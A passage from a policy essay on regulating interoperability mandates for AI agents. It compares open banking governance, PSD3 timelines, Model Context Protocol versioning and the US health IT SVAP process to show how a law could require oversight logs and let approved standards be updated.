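| New EU payment rules, entry into force to application | Not yet in force | Not yet known | 21 months |

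Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) estimated that the rules would apply in the first half of 2028, assuming formal adoption in spring 2026. The Council adopted its position only in late October, and Berryman points out that the text still needs Parliament's approval and publication before it becomes law. If it is published in January 2027, most of the rules would apply near the end of 2028, more than five years after they were proposed. The wait between publication and application alone would be about as long as MCP's developers took to replace their protocol four times.

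This comparison is a little unfair to legislators, who have to consult the public and give thousands of firms time to build. A protocol's maintainers can publish a new version and let others decide when to adopt it.

Fast revision also makes oversight harder. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions, along with the opening exchange in which an agent's software and a server agreed on a version. If a law passed in November 2025 had required services to log every agent's session number, the current version of the protocol would no longer have had one eight months later.

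Model Context Protocol (MCP) developers have since made removals more predictable. Under the current policy, a feature marked for removal normally stays in the specification for at least twelve months, or 90 days in urgent cases. Twelve months is enough time for a regulator to amend a technical rule, but probably not for a parliament to amend a law.

### The body that runs the directory and the tests

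An interoperability standard needs a body to choose its versions, run its tests and keep its directory. In UK banking that body is Open Banking, which the nine largest banks fund even though its job is to help their rivals.

An equivalent body for agents might be funded by the largest shops and agent providers. It could harm a small provider without refusing it, for example by testing for a feature that only large firms' agents have, or by taking months to fix a fault in the provider's directory entry. The provider would find this hard to prove because each decision could look like an ordinary technical judgement.

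Open Finance Brasil partly separates funding from voting power. Dias and colleagues report that large banks cover about 40% of its budget and other participants cover the rest. Brazil's regulations also set voting rights to stop large participants from dominating small ones. A standards body for AI agents could do the same, charging firms by size but limiting how many votes any one kind of firm can hold.

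Supervision of such bodies is much less developed. Dias and colleagues found no financial authority anywhere in the world with experience of supervising them, because most are outside the authorities' direct control and others are still being set up. The closest precedents they offer are umbrella organisations that help to supervise credit unions and rural banks. The UK is still deciding who should run open banking nine years after the competition authority's original order. Oversight has moved from that authority to the FCA, and new institutional arrangements, including a "Future Entity", are due.

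India may soon provide some evidence on whether a regulator can keep a standards body impartial. Sahamati, an industry group that no regulation created, enforces standards among the country's account aggregators through a code of conduct. In 2025 the Reserve Bank of India set out requirements for recognising such groups, covering their governance, dispute settlement, monitoring of members and reporting. The EU's proposal on Financial Data Access includes a similar model. Neither has yet produced such evidence.

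DRCF's *Smart Data Frameworks* (2026), a review by a forum of UK regulators, warns that data-sharing schemes could make it easier for firms to watch rivals' prices and keep their own high without agreeing to. Logs of what agents were offered at every large shop would be ideal for tracking rivals in this way. The body's monitoring staff should therefore withhold those logs from board members who work for the shops.

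Despite these dangers, the same review considers a central body essential, because separate bodies for each sector could produce incompatible rules. That seems right, but the law creating the body should also put it under a regulator that can inspect and penalise it. Brazil's central bank would need a change in the law to get these powers over Open Finance Brasil. A law for agents could also give rejected providers a right of appeal. It could require the body to publish pass rates by provider size, which would make a biased test easier to notice.

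### Fixed costs and powerful intermediaries

Compliance favours large firms when much of its cost doesn't depend on how many customers a firm has. A US certification programme for medical-records software gives some idea of how much work compliance can involve. ONC, the health agency that runs the programme, has proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove more than half of its criteria. ONC estimates that the whole proposal would save developers over 1.4 million hours in the first year, or up to 4,000 hours each on average.

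That is about two people's full-time work for a year, which is a fifth of the working time of a ten-person firm but only 0.2% of a 1,000-person firm's. The agency is arguing for deregulation, so it has a reason to overestimate the work, and medical records need more checks than a shopping agent would. Even a tenth of that work would matter to a start-up with three employees.

A small provider can avoid some of this work by connecting through an intermediary that has already done it, as many financial apps do through Plaid. Hedges reports in *Who Does the Agent Work For?* that Plaid supplies financial data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity, and that OpenAI announced a partnership with Plaid in May 2026 to let ChatGPT users connect their accounts. Hedges, a former chief data officer at Visa, is urging banks to resist the AI companies, but these are factual claims about named firms.

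Three leading AI companies use the same aggregator, Plaid, which suggests concentration but doesn't establish Plaid's market share, because the companies may use other aggregators too. A regulator could measure concentration directly by having each large service report what share of its agent requests arrives through each intermediary.

Concentration makes some oversight easier, since a regulator can inspect three large intermediaries more thoroughly than 3,000 small providers. But it weakens the threat of removal from the directory. Removing a small provider could inconvenience a few thousand people, while removing an aggregator that serves the largest AI companies might cut off millions, so the aggregator could reasonably expect the regulator not to remove it. Giving each agent its own directory entry, even when it connects through an intermediary, would let the regulator suspend one agent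 and leave the rest working.

Shared services can also help small firms. Open Finance Brasil told Dias and colleagues that its monitoring platform encourages smaller firms to join voluntarily by lowering their compliance costs. Open Finance Brasil has an interest in this being true. Dias and colleagues think it is too early to know when such savings will outweigh the cost of setting up a central body.

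Another way to cut fixed costs is to require less of specialised firms. Brazil's central bank found through monitoring that some firms work only with certain kinds of data, such as investments or foreign exchange, even though they must support the full set of interfaces. Dias and colleagues see room to let these firms support only some of the interfaces. Similarly, an agent that only checks train times shouldn't need to pass tests on payments. The regulator would then have to notice if the agent began selling tickets.

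### The dependence that a mandate could prevent

Agents may create lock-in even without a mandate, though the objections so far compare a mandate with an open market. Hedges recounts press reports that Starbucks, Lowe's, Wyndham Hotels, Little Caesars and Zillow have built a presence inside ChatGPT. Wyndham couldn't obtain basic figures on how customers used its app there. Little Caesars kept purchases off the platform to retain its customer data.

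A hotel chain that has adapted its service to one AI company's platform may have to repeat the work for the next. A mandated interface that any qualifying agent could use would let the chain do the work once and keep its own records of what agents did. It would also let a new agent provider reach the same hotels as the market leader without negotiating with each hotel.

Marro and Torr argue that interoperability in general lets a newcomer benefit from an established firm's network and lets customers use several services at once. They cite studies that link lower switching costs with more switching and stronger competition, but note that some researchers doubt this always holds. They also cite work finding that partial interoperability can have unexpected effects on competition. Governments have required interoperability before. In 2004, for example, the European Commission required Microsoft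 to disclose the specifications of some of its private protocols.

Their argument about agents also weakens the concern that a mandate would freeze standards. If a language model can write the code that translates between two formats, a shop can keep an old mandated interface while newer agents translate their requests into it. Moving to a new standard also becomes easier, which would raise the payoff from moving alone in the earlier example. But translation can't recover information that the old standard never carried. If the mandated format has no field for the agent that created a sub-agent, a translator can't add that information to the shop's log.

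Marro and Torr acknowledge that people could instead become locked in to particular agent frameworks. Requiring shops to admit every qualifying agent does little for someone whose assistant has learned their preferences over three years and can't transfer them to a competitor. To let users leave an agent provider, lawmakers would need to make it export the user's permissions and stored preferences.

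### Writing a mandate that can change

The simplest way to avoid freezing a standard in place is for the law to specify functions and leave out formats. For example, a law could require every service to refuse a removed agent within one minute, without mentioning MCP. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) observe in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* that, for AI rules in general, copying existing rules keeps things simple but entrenches them. Writing today's MCP into law would likewise provide a working standard quickly but make it hard to replace.

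The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers set technical standards for each sector through secondary legislation, which is easier to change than an Act. Brazil's system is even more flexible because Open Finance Brasil's participants work out most technical changes, and the central bank formalises them in instructions that it can amend quickly. This process takes a lot of staff time, including weekly calls with Open Finance Brasil, and the changes get less public scrutiny than a new law would.

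An overseer loses uniformity if the mandate leaves out formats. If agents' logs varied as much as bank interfaces did under PSD2, a regulator could struggle to combine records from a shop and a hotel after an incident. The law could prevent this by requiring a short list of log fields, like those in the two York ticket sellers' records, while leaving the rest of the interface free to change.

Lawmakers could also approve several protocols at once. MCP already handles its own versions this way. A server can support more than one, and it rejects requests in any other version and lists the ones it supports. Approving several protocols makes it less likely that everyone is stuck with a bad one. But a provider that wants to avoid oversight could pick the protocol that records least, so all of them would have to meet the same minimum recording requirements.

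Conformance tests are a practical way to check that minimum. As in the directory drills, a tester could remove a registered agent and see whether its next purchase fails. To pass, a protocol would also have to record the attempt. But such tests cover only what their designers thought of, and a service that passes in the laboratory may behave differently with real customers.

The US health programme addressed this weakness by making developers test their certified products in real use and report the results, but it is now scaling back this requirement. Since June 2025, according to ONC's *Standards Version Advancement Process (SVAP)*, the agency has required results only for certain criteria, mostly concerning APIs. The HTI-5 proposal, summarised in ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would cut these duties permanently. Reed Smith explains that developers would no longer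 submit test plans and would report full results only for API-focused criteria. AMIA (2026), a medical informatics association, supports lighter rules but warns that dropping criteria on privacy, security and AI transparency could create new risks. A mandate for agents would probably face similar pressure to save money by cutting checks whose benefits are hard to see.

A law could also guard against lock-in by making the regulator review the approved protocols every two years and publish its reasons for keeping them. Services might delay investment as each review approached, leaving overseers with weaker systems in the meantime. A review date is still much safer than an expiry date, which could leave agents without any supervision if the regulator or legislature missed it.

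### How US health rules admit newer versions

The Standards Version Advancement Process, or SVAP, lets developers of medical-records software use a newer version of a standard before the government changes the rule that names the old one. According to ONC's *2026 Standards Version Advancement Process (SVAP) Fact Sheet* (2026), the agency invites comments on newer versions each year, announces its choices in June and allows their use about 60 days later. For example, the regulation names the June 2023 version (6.1.0) of US Core, a guide to exchanging patient data. In 2026 ONC approved version 9.0.0, published that June, for use from 29 August.

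Before switching to a newer version of the standard, a developer with a certified product must tell its customers and its certifier that it plans to update, how the change will affect data exchange, and whether it will keep supporting the certificate for the existing version. It must then demonstrate that the product conforms to the new version. Switching is voluntary, so competitors can stay with the version in the regulation.

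Until recently, each year's approvals applied for a limited time. ONC (2026) now keeps earlier approvals available unless a later rule or policy replaces them, so a developer can choose among versions 6.1.0, 7, 8 and 9 of US Core. This makes planning easier, but a hospital may now exchange data with systems using four different versions.

In the example of the shop and the agent provider, this process would remove the penalty for moving to the new protocol, but each would still be unsure whether the other would follow. The regulation still accepts templates for clinical notes that date from August 2015, with later corrections, even though the agency has approved a release from June 2026. Developers have no deadline for replacing the old templates.

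The health agency's annual process is one of the best models available for agents, but it would need to run faster. MCP had three new versions in 2025, so an annual cycle would have skipped some of them. A regulator could consider new versions every three months and have a quicker route for security fixes. It should also have the tests ready before developers can start using a new version. The health agency's updated test tools for the 2026 versions are due by 31 December, up to four months after developers could start using those versions. That would be a long time for agents that spend money to go without proper tests.

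When some providers stay on an old version of a standard, investigators lose a complete set of comparable records. If a new version added a field identifying the agent behind each sub-agent, the field would appear only in the logs of services and providers that had upgraded, and a provider with something to hide could stay on the old version. Each old version therefore needs an end date. Twelve months' notice would match MCP's own minimum for removing features, with a shorter period for serious security flaws. Small providers could have longer, but a dishonest firm might then split into several small ones to delay the new records.
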